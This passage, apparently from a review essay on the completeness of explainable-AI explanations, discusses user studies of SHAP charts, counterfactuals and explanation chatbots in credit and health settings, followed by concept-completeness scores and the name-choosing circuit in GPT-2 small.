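The catalogue does include the user's needs, under a separate property called context, but few researchers have tried to compute it. Nauta and colleagues list 24 papers that measured output agreement and only four that used an automated measure of context. Two of these estimated how hard it would be for a person to act on a counterfactual explanation, and the other two simulated users with artificial data. A later catalogue, *Unifying VXAI*, grouped more than 400 metrics into 41 types. It has separate headings for coverage, fidelity and plausibility, but none for whether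 an explanation serves its reader's purpose.

User studies were also uncommon. Of 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at twelve major computer science conferences between 2014 and 2020, 22% reported one. Only 23% of those studies involved experts in the relevant field, which is about 16 papers, or 5% of the total. A third of the 312 papers offered only convincing-looking examples as evidence. None of the twelve conferences specialises in human-computer interaction, so the figures probably understate how much user research exists. They still suggest that people who invent explanation methods seldom test them on the intended users.

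Some researchers have principled reasons for leaving users out of evaluations. Nauta and colleagues cite critics who argue that users favour simple explanations that match their expectations, which penalises a method that accurately reports a model's odd behaviour. An explanation can also look unreasonable because either the method or the model is bad, and users can't tell which by looking at it.

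These objections support Jacovi and Goldberg's advice not to measure fidelity by ratings, but some researchers still do. In *How well can a large language model explain business processes* (2024), Fahland, Fournier and colleagues had users rate the fidelity of explanations that a language model wrote about business processes. When the researchers gave the model more information about the process, users rated its explanations as more faithful but harder to interpret. The fidelity ratings show only how faithful the explanations looked to users. This objection doesn't apply to Hoffman and colleagues' scale as long as researchers use it only to measure satisfaction.

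### Ratings compared with real decisions

A more serious problem for ratings is that people may not know which explanations help them. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) tested this with photographs of 24 plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four other plates it considered similar or listed the main ingredients it had recognised.

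In the first experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and an explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. Buçinca and colleagues call this test of simulatability a proxy task because predicting an AI is rarely anyone's real goal. In the second experiment, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with both kinds of explanation, one kind in each half of the session. Another 19 saw recommendations without explanations, and 18 had no AI.

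| | Similar plates | List of ingredients |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Predicting the AI** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| **Deciding with the AI's help** | | |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Helpfulness (1 to 5) | 3.65 | 3.92 |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who had to predict the AI's decisions preferred the similar plates, while people who had to make decisions themselves preferred the ingredients. Yet the similar plates helped people catch more of the AI's mistakes. In one case, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and a participant could see the mistake by comparing the photographs. A developer who looked only at the ratings from the decision task or the scores from the prediction task would not have had this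 reason to choose the similar plates. The main results held when Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up.

People's preference for ingredients made little difference to their overall accuracy because the AI was usually right. Accuracy works out at about 74% with the similar plates and 73% with the ingredients, and the difference was not significant. The choice of explanation matters mainly where the AI's mistakes have serious consequences. Neither explanation made people more accurate than the AI alone, which was right 75% of the time.

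People who saw explanations found the AI more helpful than people who saw only its recommendations (3.78 compared with 3.26), and they made more correct decisions (74% compared with 68%). Ratings were therefore consistent with performance on whether to give an explanation, but they were a poor guide to which explanation to give. None of the questions was about completeness, so the experiment is evidence about subjective usefulness and trust.

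Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the difference between the two groups. People who predicted the AI had to study the explanations, and they preferred the kind that took less thought. People who made their own decisions could skip the explanations. The researchers suspect that many of them found the ingredient lists too demanding, went along with the AI instead of checking it, and took the harder explanation as a sign of competence. As partial support, they report that eight of 11 people who thought aloud while making decisions preferred the similar plates, perhaps because talking made them think harder. This account is plausible, but the experiments didn't measure how closely anyone read the explanations.

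### Feeling able to predict a system

*Perceived System Predictability*, a 2026 study, compared how well people could predict a system with how well they felt they could. The system classed restaurant reviews as positive or negative by looking up each word's score in a dictionary and adding the scores. It made systematic mistakes, such as classing "Wasn't good..." as positive. Two hundred people each saw 20 reviews with the system's answers, half of them wrong, and then predicted its answers to new sentences. Afterwards they rated six statements, including ones about whether the system behaved predictably and whether they could tell why it made its decisions.

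The researchers divided participants into eight groups of 25. Some saw no explanation, some saw the reviews with important words highlighted, and some saw each word's importance in a bar chart. Half the people in each of these conditions could also type in their own sentences. The last two groups saw no explanations and used a system whose word scores varied at random.

Explanations changed how predictable people felt the system was, but not how many of its answers they predicted correctly. Randomness made people's predictions worse without making the system feel less predictable.

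The explanations were sound because they were based on the word scores, and the model only adds up positive and negative word scores. But they showed how much each word counted without showing whether it counted as positive or negative. That is a large omission for such a model, and it may be part of why the explanations didn't help people predict it. If so, an explanation missing information people needed still changed how well they felt they could predict the model.

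People's ratings of predictability had a nonlinear relationship with how many answers they predicted correctly. Scores on a broader questionnaire about transparency, understandability and predictability had no significant relationship with correct predictions, and people who trusted the system more tended to predict it less well. So a rating seems to be more informative when the question is close to the ability researchers care about, such as asking people whether they can tell what the system will do next rather than whether they trust it.

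*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* suggests that people may misjudge explanations because they are new to the task. Its participants were beginners who, the paper argues, couldn't consciously tell which explanations were powerful, even though the better ones improved their performance. If this is right, ratings will be least reliable among newcomers, who are often the people an explanation is meant for.

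Researchers still rely on ratings alone. Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Can AI Help Explain AI?*, showed 128 people charts from SHAP, LIME and other methods, with and without a description written by a language model. The descriptions raised perceived understanding by 0.35 points and perceived trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales, and the gains appeared in all seven scenarios. Truss and colleagues acknowledge having no objective measure of what people understood. The descriptions may well have helped people read the charts, but they could also have made people more confident about charts they still misread.

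### Why ask users at all

Even a complete explanation has no effect on people who ignore it. Despite their results, Buçinca and colleagues consider trust and preference worth measuring because these ratings may predict whether people will pay attention to an AI and its explanations during real work. They recommend using ratings alongside tests of performance.

*Perceived System Predictability* makes a similar case with a study of teaching. Students in classes built around active exercises learned more than students in lectures, but felt that they had learned less. An exam alone would have shown teachers that the exercises worked, but not that this feeling could put students off them. The paper also cites a review of many software studies, which found that people's preferences generally match their performance, with some clear exceptions. Ratings may therefore be less misleading on average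 than they appear in experiments designed to expose their flaws.

Users also know things that nobody can compute from the model. The applicant knows whether she wants to reapply next month, challenge the refusal or just understand it, and she can tell whether the letter answered her question. Her answer to the questionnaire is the best evidence available of user-centred completeness, at least if she has a clear question in mind.

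A user can't notice that a factor is missing if she has no reason to suspect it. The law students had no sign that race was missing from the bail rules. Users sometimes detect an omission, like the listener in the music study who complained about loudness, but only when the explanation looks odd.

The statement "this explanation seems complete" mixes judgements about usefulness to the user and fidelity to the model. A user may agree because the explanation answered her question or because she can't think of anything it left out. Researchers could separate the two judgements by asking users what they still want to know and checking the explanation against the model themselves.

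### Completeness for auditing and for decisions

If the right amount of completeness depends on an explanation's purpose, researchers need to know which purposes call for more. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 35 researchers and data scientists who work on explanations and 32 crowd workers with investing experience on this question. Participants read about an AI application and several reasons for wanting an explanation of it. For each reason, they rated the importance of 12 criteria on a scale from 1 to 5.

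Each expert considered one of five applications: investment advice, loans, hiring, medical diagnosis or the risk of reoffending. The crowd workers all considered investment advice. They first had to learn the criteria through examples about film recommendations, and they skipped the questions about improving a model, since few had ever built one. Liao and colleagues defined a complete explanation as one that covers all the components the AI uses, or that helps people understand many of its recommendations. The average ratings for completeness were:

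| Reason for wanting an explanation | Experts | Crowd workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Auditing the model | 4.37 | 4.19 |
| Learning about the subject | 4.00 | 4.09 |
| Adjusting how the system behaves | 3.80 | 3.72 |
| Improving the model | 3.67 | Not asked |
| Judging what the system can do | 3.23 | 3.69 |
| Making a decision with its help | 3.11 | 3.59 |

For auditing, both groups ranked completeness third out of the 12 criteria. For decisions, the crowd workers ranked it tenth and the experts ranked it last. The experts' ratings didn't vary significantly between applications, so the explanation's purpose seems to matter more than the application.

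The few experts who gave reasons drew the same distinction. One said that checking legal compliance requires explanations that are truthful and cover every component of the system. Another said that completeness matters for understanding a whole system, but that someone making a single decision mostly needs to know how certain the AI is, so they can take its prediction with "a grain of salt". A third thought that leaving out some details could help people who are new to a system and want to know whether it suits their use.

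The rating for soundness, which Liao and colleagues call faithfulness, depended less on the purpose than the rating for completeness did. With both groups combined, soundness fell from 4.66 for auditing to 4.22 for decisions, while completeness fell from 4.28 to 3.34. Kulesza and colleagues had advised designers to give up some soundness before completeness when explanations become too much work, but for decisions, the people in this survey would have given up completeness first.

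Participants also cared a great deal about whether an explanation states its limits, such as the conditions under which it holds (4.36 for auditing and 4.24 for decisions). Stating the limits is a way to shorten an explanation without misleading people, and it would meet Gilpin and colleagues' objection to simplified descriptions whose limits users can't see. The bank's letter could say, for example, that it names one change that would have led to approval and doesn't list everything the model considered.

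For decisions, the crowd workers rated compactness 2.84, the lowest of the 12 criteria, although they rated ease of understanding 4.19. They may have been reluctant to call missing information a benefit. People who actually had to read a long explanation before every decision might answer differently.

That doubt applies to the whole survey, because the participants were imagining needs rather than using explanations. Few of the crowd workers had likely audited a model, and the food experiment showed how much preferences can change with the task. Liao and colleagues warn that the sample was small and that stated opinions may not match behaviour. The ranking of the purposes is more believable than the exact ratings, since the two groups broadly agreed on it and the reasons make sense.

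Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings to choose an explanation method. A developer would score each method on every criterion, weight each score by the criterion's importance for the intended use, and add up the results. If the developer used the combined ratings directly as weights, completeness would make up about 10% of the total for auditing and 7% for decisions, so the purpose would barely change the result. Adding up scores also lets high scores for clarity and consistency offset a low score for completeness, which would be unacceptable to an auditor who wants to know whether the bail model uses race.

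## Credit applicants who read more into an explanation than it says

Participants in Liao and colleagues' survey wanted explanations to state their limits. In experiments on loans and health risks, people who weren't told these limits often drew conclusions the explanation didn't support, and many were confident in them.

### The illusion of explanatory depth

People tend to think they understand how a bicycle or a rainbow works until they have to explain it. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil named this overconfidence the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. It is stronger for how things work than for facts, such as the names of capitals, or for procedures, such as baking. One suggested cause is that people can tell when they have finished naming a capital, but find it hard to imagine what a complete explanation of a complex system would contain.

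Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, looked for the same illusion among people who used SHAP explanations. Participants acted as private lenders on a website where people request loans. A model of 100 decision trees predicted each borrower's risk of default from seven features. Participants saw a table of 16 requests, with red shading on the features that raised the predicted risk and blue on those that lowered it. They could also load other requests and try hypothetical ones. Each explanation covered only one borrower, so participants had to work out the model's general behaviour by comparing cases.

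Forty people took part with a moderator on a video call, and 107 took part alone online. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A 4 meant they thought they knew the relative importance of the features, and a 7 meant they thought they also understood how the features interact.

| Average rating after… | With a moderator | Online |
| --- | --- | --- |
| seeing predictions without explanations | Not asked | 4.33 |
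| exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| writing down how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| seeing their test results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

On average, participants answered 2.9 of the eight questions correctly with a moderator and 2.7 online; guessing would have scored 1.9. Writing an explanation lowered ratings significantly only in the moderated group, who spent about 11 minutes on it, while the online group spent seven. Most online participants noticed the gaps in their understanding only when they saw their results.

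The study shows that people overrated their understanding, but the explanations probably caused only a small part of this. Online participants already rated their understanding at 4.33 before seeing any explanations, which then added about 0.4. Nobody took the test without explanations, so the study can't show how much people learned from them. A score of three out of eight would also lower most people's confidence, even if they roughly understood the model but couldn't pick the right risk band out of five.

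Still, most questionnaires ask for a rating right after the explanation, when ratings were highest here. Inflated ratings could also affect trust. When Truss and colleagues added written descriptions to charts, the increase in perceived understanding partly explained the increase in trust.

### Statements that the explanation can't settle

Someone can fail a prediction test because they misread what an explanation shows or because they think it shows something it doesn't. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested for the two mistakes separately. They gave 200 people in the UK explanations of models that predict whether someone is at high risk of a chronic disease. Each model was either a decision tree or a weighted sum of the features. These models are simple enough that the researchers could make every explanation exactly accurate, so low fidelity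 couldn't have caused any mistakes.

Each participant saw four types of explanation and judged two statements about each as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation settled only one of the two statements. For instance, one counterfactual gave lower values of glucose and body mass index (BMI) that would have put a person at low risk. One statement was that these two features had influenced the person's result the most. The counterfactual didn't settle this, because the smallest change that reverses a result need not involve the features that contributed most to it.

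The share of participants who judged the answerable statement correctly was 85% with a map of how the prediction changes as two features vary, 68% with a chart of each feature's overall importance, 53% with a counterfactual, and 50% with the model itself, shown as a formula or a tree. People did much worse on the unanswerable statements. With counterfactuals, 39% correctly chose "cannot infer", and the paper's regression results imply roughly 20% to 27% for the other three types. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. On average, participants chose "cannot infer" for 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was the right answer for four.

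Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more likely to mislead. The best evidence is the comparison between the map and the counterfactual, because both were tested with the same unanswerable statement. The map was much easier to read, but fewer people recognised that it couldn't show whether the statement was true. But the pattern doesn't hold across all four types of explanation. The model itself was the hardest to read, yet people were not significantly better at recognising its limits than those of the map or the importance chart. People who scored well on the answerable statements also didn't do significantly worse on the unanswerable ones. A safer conclusion is that understanding what an explanation shows does little to stop people assuming that it shows more.

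Some of the mistakes may have come from general knowledge instead. One unanswerable statement about the importance chart was that a higher BMI and insulin level would increase the model's predicted risk of diabetes. Someone who has heard that a high BMI is a risk factor might choose "true" without inferring anything from the chart.

Participants were also poor judges of their own mistakes. Those who were right were more confident than those who were wrong when a statement was answerable, but less confident when it was unanswerable. The difference on unanswerable statements was significant for the importance chart and the model itself.

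The formula or tree is a complete explanation of the model, because it is enough to reproduce every output. But when participants rated whether each explanation was sufficiently detailed, they rated the formula or tree lower than the map or the importance chart. They gave the lowest ratings to counterfactuals, the type whose limits they recognised best. With only four types, this link between low ratings and recognised limits could be a coincidence, but a later experiment on credit decisions found a similar one.

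### What nine people inferred about a credit score

*Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) studied explanations of a model that decides whether to raise someone's credit card limit. The model is a small neural network trained on real credit data. It scores applicants from 0 to 100 using six features, including the share of payments made on time and the number of loans. Applicants need at least 50 to get the increase.

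The researchers first interviewed nine people who had applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. Each interviewee looked at three explanations for "Alex", an applicant with a score of 31:

- a SHAP chart of how much each feature had raised or lowered his score, compared with a baseline
- a set of curves, each showing how his score would change if one feature changed and the others stayed the same (researchers call this individual conditional expectation, or ICE)
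- a counterfactual with the smallest changes that would bring him to 50

Interviewees saw the explanations one at a time and answered the same four questions about each. No explanation covered all four:

| Question | SHAP chart | Curves | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Which features had the biggest impact on Alex's score? | Yes | No | No |
| Did his current value of a feature raise or lower his score? | Yes | No | No |
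| Would a higher value raise or lower his score? | No | Yes | No |
| What could he change to reach 50? | No | Yes | Yes |

Interviewees generally answered correctly when the explanation contained the answer. When it didn't, they rarely said so and instead assumed some rule about how the explanation worked. Four of the nine used the SHAP chart to say what a higher value would do. Seven assumed that the features in the counterfactual were the most important ones. All nine ranked the features by the shape or steepness of the curves and assumed that Alex's curves applied to other applicants.

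Such assumptions can lead to bad advice. One interviewee saw in the SHAP chart that three features had lowered Alex's score, and concluded that the values of those features were too low. In the toy credit model, the refused applicant's attribution for loans is −4. By the interviewee's reasoning, she should take out another loan, but a fourth loan would lower her score from −1 to −3.

Ranking features by the steepness of their curves can also fail. Loans have the steepest curve in the toy model, since each loan lowers the score by two points. But if an applicant has one loan, the same number as the typical applicant used as the baseline, her attribution for loans is zero, because her loan doesn't make her score differ from the baseline score.

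Xuan and colleagues call these explanations "leaky", a term borrowed from software development. A leaky abstraction is a simplification that works until the user needs to know the details it hides. People can read the largest bar off a SHAP chart without knowing how SHAP works, but they need to know something about the method to see that the chart doesn't show what to change. So whether an explanation is leaky depends on the user's question. Participants in the music study made a related mistake when they assumed that the recommender used information that wasn't on a full list of its inputs.

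### Adding more explanations

Giving people the missing information doesn't guarantee that they will use it. In the second part of the interviews, people saw all three explanations together, so the answer to every question was on the screen. They often still settled on the explanation they found most intuitive and used it for every question. One interviewee ranked the features by their curves, saw that the SHAP chart seemed to match, and took this as confirmation that curves show importance. Another couldn't make sense of the SHAP chart and ignored it.

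Interviewees then used a chatbot that answered each question with a suitable explanation. This made information easier to find, but they often kept their earlier misreadings. One person read about feature importance and still believed that the features in a counterfactual must be the important ones. The chatbot had given the right explanation but hadn't pointed out what was wrong with the first interpretation. Nine interviews are too few to show how common this is.

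Larger experiments have also found limited benefits from additional explanations. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?*, He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju (2025) had 306 people judge loan applications, first alone and then with an AI's advice. Participants could consult five types of explanation through either a dashboard or a chatbot. The chatbot improved understanding and trust only slightly compared with the dashboard, and people in both conditions relied too much on the AI. A chatbot powered by a language model increased this overreliance. The researchers suspect that the explanations created an illusion of explanatory depth.

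Waterschoot, Yera Toledo and colleagues (2025), in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?*, tested 271 people on a system that recommends restaurants to groups. Adding a sentence about the rule behind the recommendation, with or without a bar chart, improved neither people's ratings of their own understanding nor their test performance. The content of the sentence may be one reason. For example, one rule picks the restaurant whose lowest rating is highest, but users were told only that nobody in the group had a real problem with the choice, which isn't enough to apply the rule.

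In *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI*, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) suggest choosing additional explanations more carefully. A complementary explanation corrects what people are likely to infer wrongly from the first one. Suppose a feature attribution shows that cholesterol contributed most to someone's predicted risk of a heart attack. The person may conclude that lowering cholesterol is enough to reduce the predicted risk. A counterfactual could show that the smallest change that would reduce it is lower blood pressure combined with more exercise. The counterfactual alone might suggest that blood pressure and exercise contributed most, which the attribution would correct.

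The two explanations should overlap a little, so that people can connect them, but not so much that the second is a waste of effort. Xuan and colleagues express the benefit of the second as a subtraction:

new information = information in the second explanation − information the two share

A counterfactual overlaps too much with decision rules, because both describe which feature values lead to which outcome. It overlaps too little with overall feature importance, which concerns everyone rather than a single person. The paper doesn't settle on a unit for the information in a chart, so the formula is more a guide to thinking than a calculation. It also leaves tests with users to later work.

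### Telling people what an explanation doesn't cover

The 2026 study tested this idea with a chatbot called Explanation Navigator. The researchers gave it a description of what each type of explanation is for, how it works, and which conclusions it doesn't support. A language model compares each user question with the description of the explanation on the screen. If a user looking at a curve asks which feature mattered most, the chatbot explains that the curve can't rank features because it varies only one at a time. It then shows a SHAP chart that ranks them.

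The researchers assigned 316 people to six groups of 51 to 54. Three groups saw SHAP charts and three saw curves. For each type of explanation, one group had only the explanation and a short note on what it shows. A second group could also use a restricted chatbot, which explained the limits of the chart or curve but didn't offer another explanation. The third group had the full version of the chatbot.

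Everyone began with two sample applicants, and people with a chatbot had to ask it at least five questions about each. Everyone then took a test on two new applicants, without the chatbot. The test had five questions per applicant: the four from the interviews and one about whether a pattern held for all applicants. The explanation contained the answers to four of the ten questions. For the other six, the correct response was "cannot tell from this explanation", which was an option on every question.

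| What people had before the test | Chart: answerable questions | Chart: unanswerable questions | Curve: unanswerable questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explanation only | 67.6% | 28.7% | 16.4% |
| Explanation and its limits | 79.2% | 49.7% | 34.3% |
| Explanation, its limits and a second explanation | 80.4% | 65.7% | 60.6% |

Without a chatbot, people using the chart recognised unanswerable questions about as often as they would have by guessing at random, and people using the curve did so less often. Information about the limits raised the rate by 21 percentage points for the chart and 18 for the curve. The second explanation raised it by another 16 points for the chart and 26 for the curve. Even then, people missed more than a third of the unanswerable questions.

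Scores on the answerable questions also rose, which suggests that the chatbots did not simply teach people to choose "cannot tell" more often. Doing so would have raised scores on the unanswerable questions, where it was always the right answer, but lowered them on the answerable ones. For the curve, too, the full version raised accuracy on answerable questions by 13 points.

The comparison with the first group probably overstates the benefit of the chatbots. Chatbot users got instructions to find out what the explanation could and could not provide, along with suggested questions close to those on the test. They also spent about 16 minutes on the study, compared with 10 for the first group. The comparison between the two chatbots is fairer, because their users got the same instructions and spent about the same time. However, no group received a second explanation without a statement of limits,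 so the evidence that people need both still depends on the nine interviews.

### Better understanding, lower ratings

After the test, participants rated from 1 to 7 whether the explanation was sufficiently detailed, which is close to measuring how complete they thought it was. Among people who saw the SHAP chart, those who had learned about its limits understood it better than those who had only seen the chart, but gave it significantly lower ratings. People who had also received a second explanation understood the chart's limits best, and they gave significantly higher ratings than those who had only learned about the limits.

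The lower ratings are reasonable. The chart omits information people wanted, such as what the applicant could change, and the statement of limits drew their attention to this. Some people who rated the chart higher were probably crediting it with answers they had made up. A developer who relied on this rating would have concluded that the statement made the explanation worse. Developers judged by such ratings therefore have a reason to leave the limits out, which is the sort of incentive Gilpin and colleagues warned about.

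The recovery in ratings is harder to interpret. Participants were supposed to rate the original chart, but those with the full chatbot may have been rating all the explanations together. If so, they were right that these covered more. If they were rating only the chart, its omissions troubled them less once they knew where to find the missing information.

For the curve, the ratings did not differ significantly, even though information about its limits improved understanding nearly as much. So the result comes from only one of two explanation types, with about 50 people in each group. The researchers also tested several ratings, which made at least one significant difference more likely by chance. The result needs to be replicated before anyone treats it as a general rule.

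People's ratings of how easy the explanation was to understand didn't differ significantly between groups, despite large differences in what they had understood. But for both the chart and the curve, people rated the full chatbot more useful than the restricted one, which agrees with the test results. In this study, ratings of usefulness were a better guide to understanding than ratings of completeness.

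### Complete for which question?

The SHAP chart satisfies the completeness axiom, since its bars add up to the difference between Alex's score and the baseline. It is also complete in the user-centred sense for someone who wants to know which features mattered most. It is incomplete for someone who wants to know what to change, and a more precise chart of the same kind wouldn't help. Explanation scope therefore has to be judged against particular questions, much as Miller judges an explanation by the contrast the person has in mind.

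In the chatbot records, about 78% of people's questions went beyond the explanation they were shown. That figure is probably too high for ordinary use, because the instructions encouraged people to explore the explanation's limits and a language model sorted the questions. Among the questions that the explanations couldn't answer, the most common was what to change for the SHAP chart, and which features mattered most for the curve. A bank that sends applicants a SHAP chart could therefore include a counterfactual and a sentence on why the chart can't replace it. It wouldn't need to list everything else the chart leaves out, which Xuan and colleagues consider impractical and likely to overwhelm people.

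Xuan and colleagues want researchers to add unanswerable questions to their tests of explanations. This seems right, because a test with only answerable questions would have missed most of the misunderstanding in their study. But unanswerable questions don't measure how much harm the misunderstanding does, because an unsupported answer can still be correct. In the toy model, each extra loan lowers every applicant's score by two points, so someone who assumed that one applicant's curve applied to another would be right about the effect of a loan. That answer would still count as wrong on the test, since the curve doesn't guarantee it. The researchers didn't report how often people's unsupported answers matched the model, or whether the chatbot led to better decisions.

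The online study covered one credit scenario and two types of explanation, and most participants knew little about AI. Experts also misread explanations, but they may make different assumptions. The chatbot also made mistakes, choosing a suitable explanation for 83 of 100 sampled questions. Participants had to ask questions, which is perhaps the biggest difference from real use. An applicant who thinks she already knows from the chart what to change has no reason to ask the chatbot about it.

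## Explanations built from a model's internal parts

A credit applicant can only compare a model's inputs with its outputs, but researchers who study neural networks can also look inside. They often explain an output by naming the internal parts that produced it. They can then switch those parts off and run the network again to test directly whether the explanation left something out. But a full account of a large network would be about as useful to researchers as the bank's printout is to the applicant.

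### Concepts that preserve the model's accuracy

Each layer of a neural network turns one list of numbers into another, called the layer's activations. In *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), Yeh, Kim and colleagues define a concept as a direction in the space of a layer's possible activations. In a classifier of animal photographs, for example, they found a direction that matched patches of grass and was important for recognising squirrels, rabbits and bobcats.

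Earlier methods could find concepts that mattered to a model, but couldn't show whether they had found enough of them. Yeh and colleagues test this by throwing away everything about the input except its concepts:

1. Run the model up to the chosen layer and measure how closely each part of the input matches each concept, counting weak matches as zero.
2. Train a small extra network to rebuild the layer's activations from these measurements alone.
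3. Feed the rebuilt activations through the rest of the original model and count the correct answers.

They then rescale the result so that guessing scores 0 and the full model scores 1:

completeness score = (accuracy from concepts − accuracy of guessing) ÷ (accuracy of full model − accuracy of guessing)

One of their models classified film reviews as positive or negative with 90% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Four concepts had a completeness score of 0.97, so predictions from those concepts alone must have been right for about 88.8% of reviews: (88.8 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50) = 0.97.

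This score compares how often the two versions are right, not whether they give the same answers. The full model is wrong on 10% of reviews and the concept version on 11.2%, so a completeness score of 0.97 is compatible with the two agreeing on anywhere from about 79% of reviews, if they share no mistakes, to about 99%, if the concept version repeats all of the full model's mistakes. They probably make mostly the same mistakes, since some reviews are hard for any model, but the score alone doesn't establish this.

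The score also applies to a set of concepts as a whole, so concepts that score 0 separately can score highly together. Suppose a model answers "yes" when exactly one of two concepts is present, and each is present half the time. Someone who knows only whether one concept is present can only guess the answer, so each concept scores 0 alone, while the pair scores 1. Yeh and colleagues divide the credit by applying Shapley values to the completeness score, a method they call ConceptSHAP. In this example, it gives each concept 0.5.

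In the film reviews, one concept matched harsh phrases with words such as "worst" and "awful", and another matched milder complaints with words such as "not" and "too". The milder concept had the higher ConceptSHAP value, 0.31 compared with 0.28. But adding harsh phrases to the end of every review lowered the model's average rating from 0.52 to 0.10, while adding milder ones lowered it only to 0.36. The researchers suspect that the milder concept helps the model with lukewarm reviews that the harsh one misses. So a concept's share of completeness doesn't measure how strongly it changes the output.

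A high score doesn't make the concepts readable either. A set with as many directions as the layer has numbers could rebuild the activations almost exactly and still be as hard to read as a printout of them. Yeh and colleagues therefore search for concepts that score highly, differ from one another, and closely match their nearest examples in the training data.

A test of the results with 20 people used artificial images that contained up to 15 kinds of shape, only five of which affected the correct answer. For each concept, participants saw the ten closest image patches and named the shape the patches had in common. Participants identified all five relevant shapes with the new method, and between 2.8 and 3.9 on average with four versions of older methods.

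Participants agreed almost as closely about the older concepts, giving the most common answer for 4.4 to 4.8 of the five. The pictures were clear enough but showed the wrong shapes, and participants could not have told from them that a relevant shape was missing. The study was small, with eight people per method, and it tested only whether people could name a concept, not whether they could predict the model's answers or fix a fault in it.

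### A circuit for choosing a name

A part of a network can matter only when another part is missing, which makes it easy to overlook. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) ran into this problem in *Interpretability in the Wild*, when they studied how GPT-2 small, an early language model, finishes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary".

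GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, components that move information from one position in the text to another. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, called a logit. Wang and colleagues measured performance by subtracting the logit for the wrong name, "John", from the logit for the right name, "Mary". The average difference was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.

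"Interpretability in the Wild" defines a circuit as a subset of the model's parts that is responsible for some behaviour. To test a circuit, the researchers knocked out everything outside it. Setting an attention head's output to zero gave erratic results, because later parts may rely on its usual value, so the researchers instead replaced each output with its average over similar sentences that had three unrelated names. This keeps information about the grammar but removes information about which name occurred twice.

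The circuit has 26 attention heads, which carry out three main steps. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and a third group, the "name movers", copies the remaining name to the output.

### Three tests of a circuit

Write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference and F(C) for the circuit's, with everything outside the circuit knocked out. C∖K is the circuit without a set of parts K, and M∖K is the full model without the same parts. Wang and colleagues propose three tests:

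- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every set K of parts in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every part v in the circuit, there is a set K of other parts in it for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

"Faithfulness" has a narrower meaning here than for Jacovi and Goldberg. It requires the circuit to perform as well as the model, which is less strict than completeness and close to the sufficiency test Papenmeier and colleagues ran on their highlighted words.

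Suppose a model contains two identical mechanisms, A and B, and either is enough to produce a logit difference of 3.5. An explanation that includes only A passes the faithfulness test, because A alone performs as well as the model. Removing A from both the explanation and the model leaves the explanation with nothing, so it scores 0, while the model still has B and scores 3.5. This reveals B, because the model keeps working when the explanation implies that it should fail. If the explanation had included both mechanisms, the two scores would have matched after any removal.

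GPT-2 small has such spares. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all the name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads that normally did little to move the right name to the output had started doing so. They added eight of these "backup name movers" to the circuit. They suspect that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that randomly disables parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

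The backup heads also show why the minimality test allows other parts to be missing. Removing a backup head from an intact circuit may change little, so the head would look unnecessary. Its contribution appears once the name mover heads have been removed too.

### How the circuit did

The circuit did reasonably well on the faithfulness test, with a logit difference within 0.46 of the model's, or 87% of the full performance. A simpler circuit without the backups came even closer, within 0.1, so it would look better if judged by performance alone.

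A full test of completeness would mean trying every set of the 26 heads, more than 67 million sets. Wang and colleagues tried random sets, then groups of heads with the same role. On these tests they found only small differences between the full circuit and the model, while the simpler circuit did visibly worse. They then searched for the most damaging set by adding one part at a time, and found differences of up to 3.09, or 87% of the model's original score. In this search, the full circuit did about as badly as the simpler one. Every part passed the minimality test, although some changed the score by as little as 1% of the original.

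The circuit is therefore incomplete by the paper's own definition. The backups contribute little to the choice of "Mary" in an ordinary sentence, so an explanation of how the model normally works can omit them with little loss. But they matter a great deal to someone who wants to remove a behaviour. If a bank deleted the parts of its model that responded to age, a backup could make the model respond to age again.

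Because the circuit relies on detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues predicted that repeating the other name as well would cause the model to make errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John hands over the drink, and the model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, this happened only 0.4% of the time. The circuit was therefore useful even though it is an incomplete explanation, but this is a modest example because the researchers concede that someone could have thought of these sentences without it.

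The tests also cover only the attention heads. GPT-2's other main components, called MLPs, process each position in the text separately. Wang and colleagues left them running throughout these tests. When they knocked out all the MLPs after the first layer, the model couldn't do the task. Even a circuit that passed every test would therefore not explain what the MLPs do.

### Circuits since then

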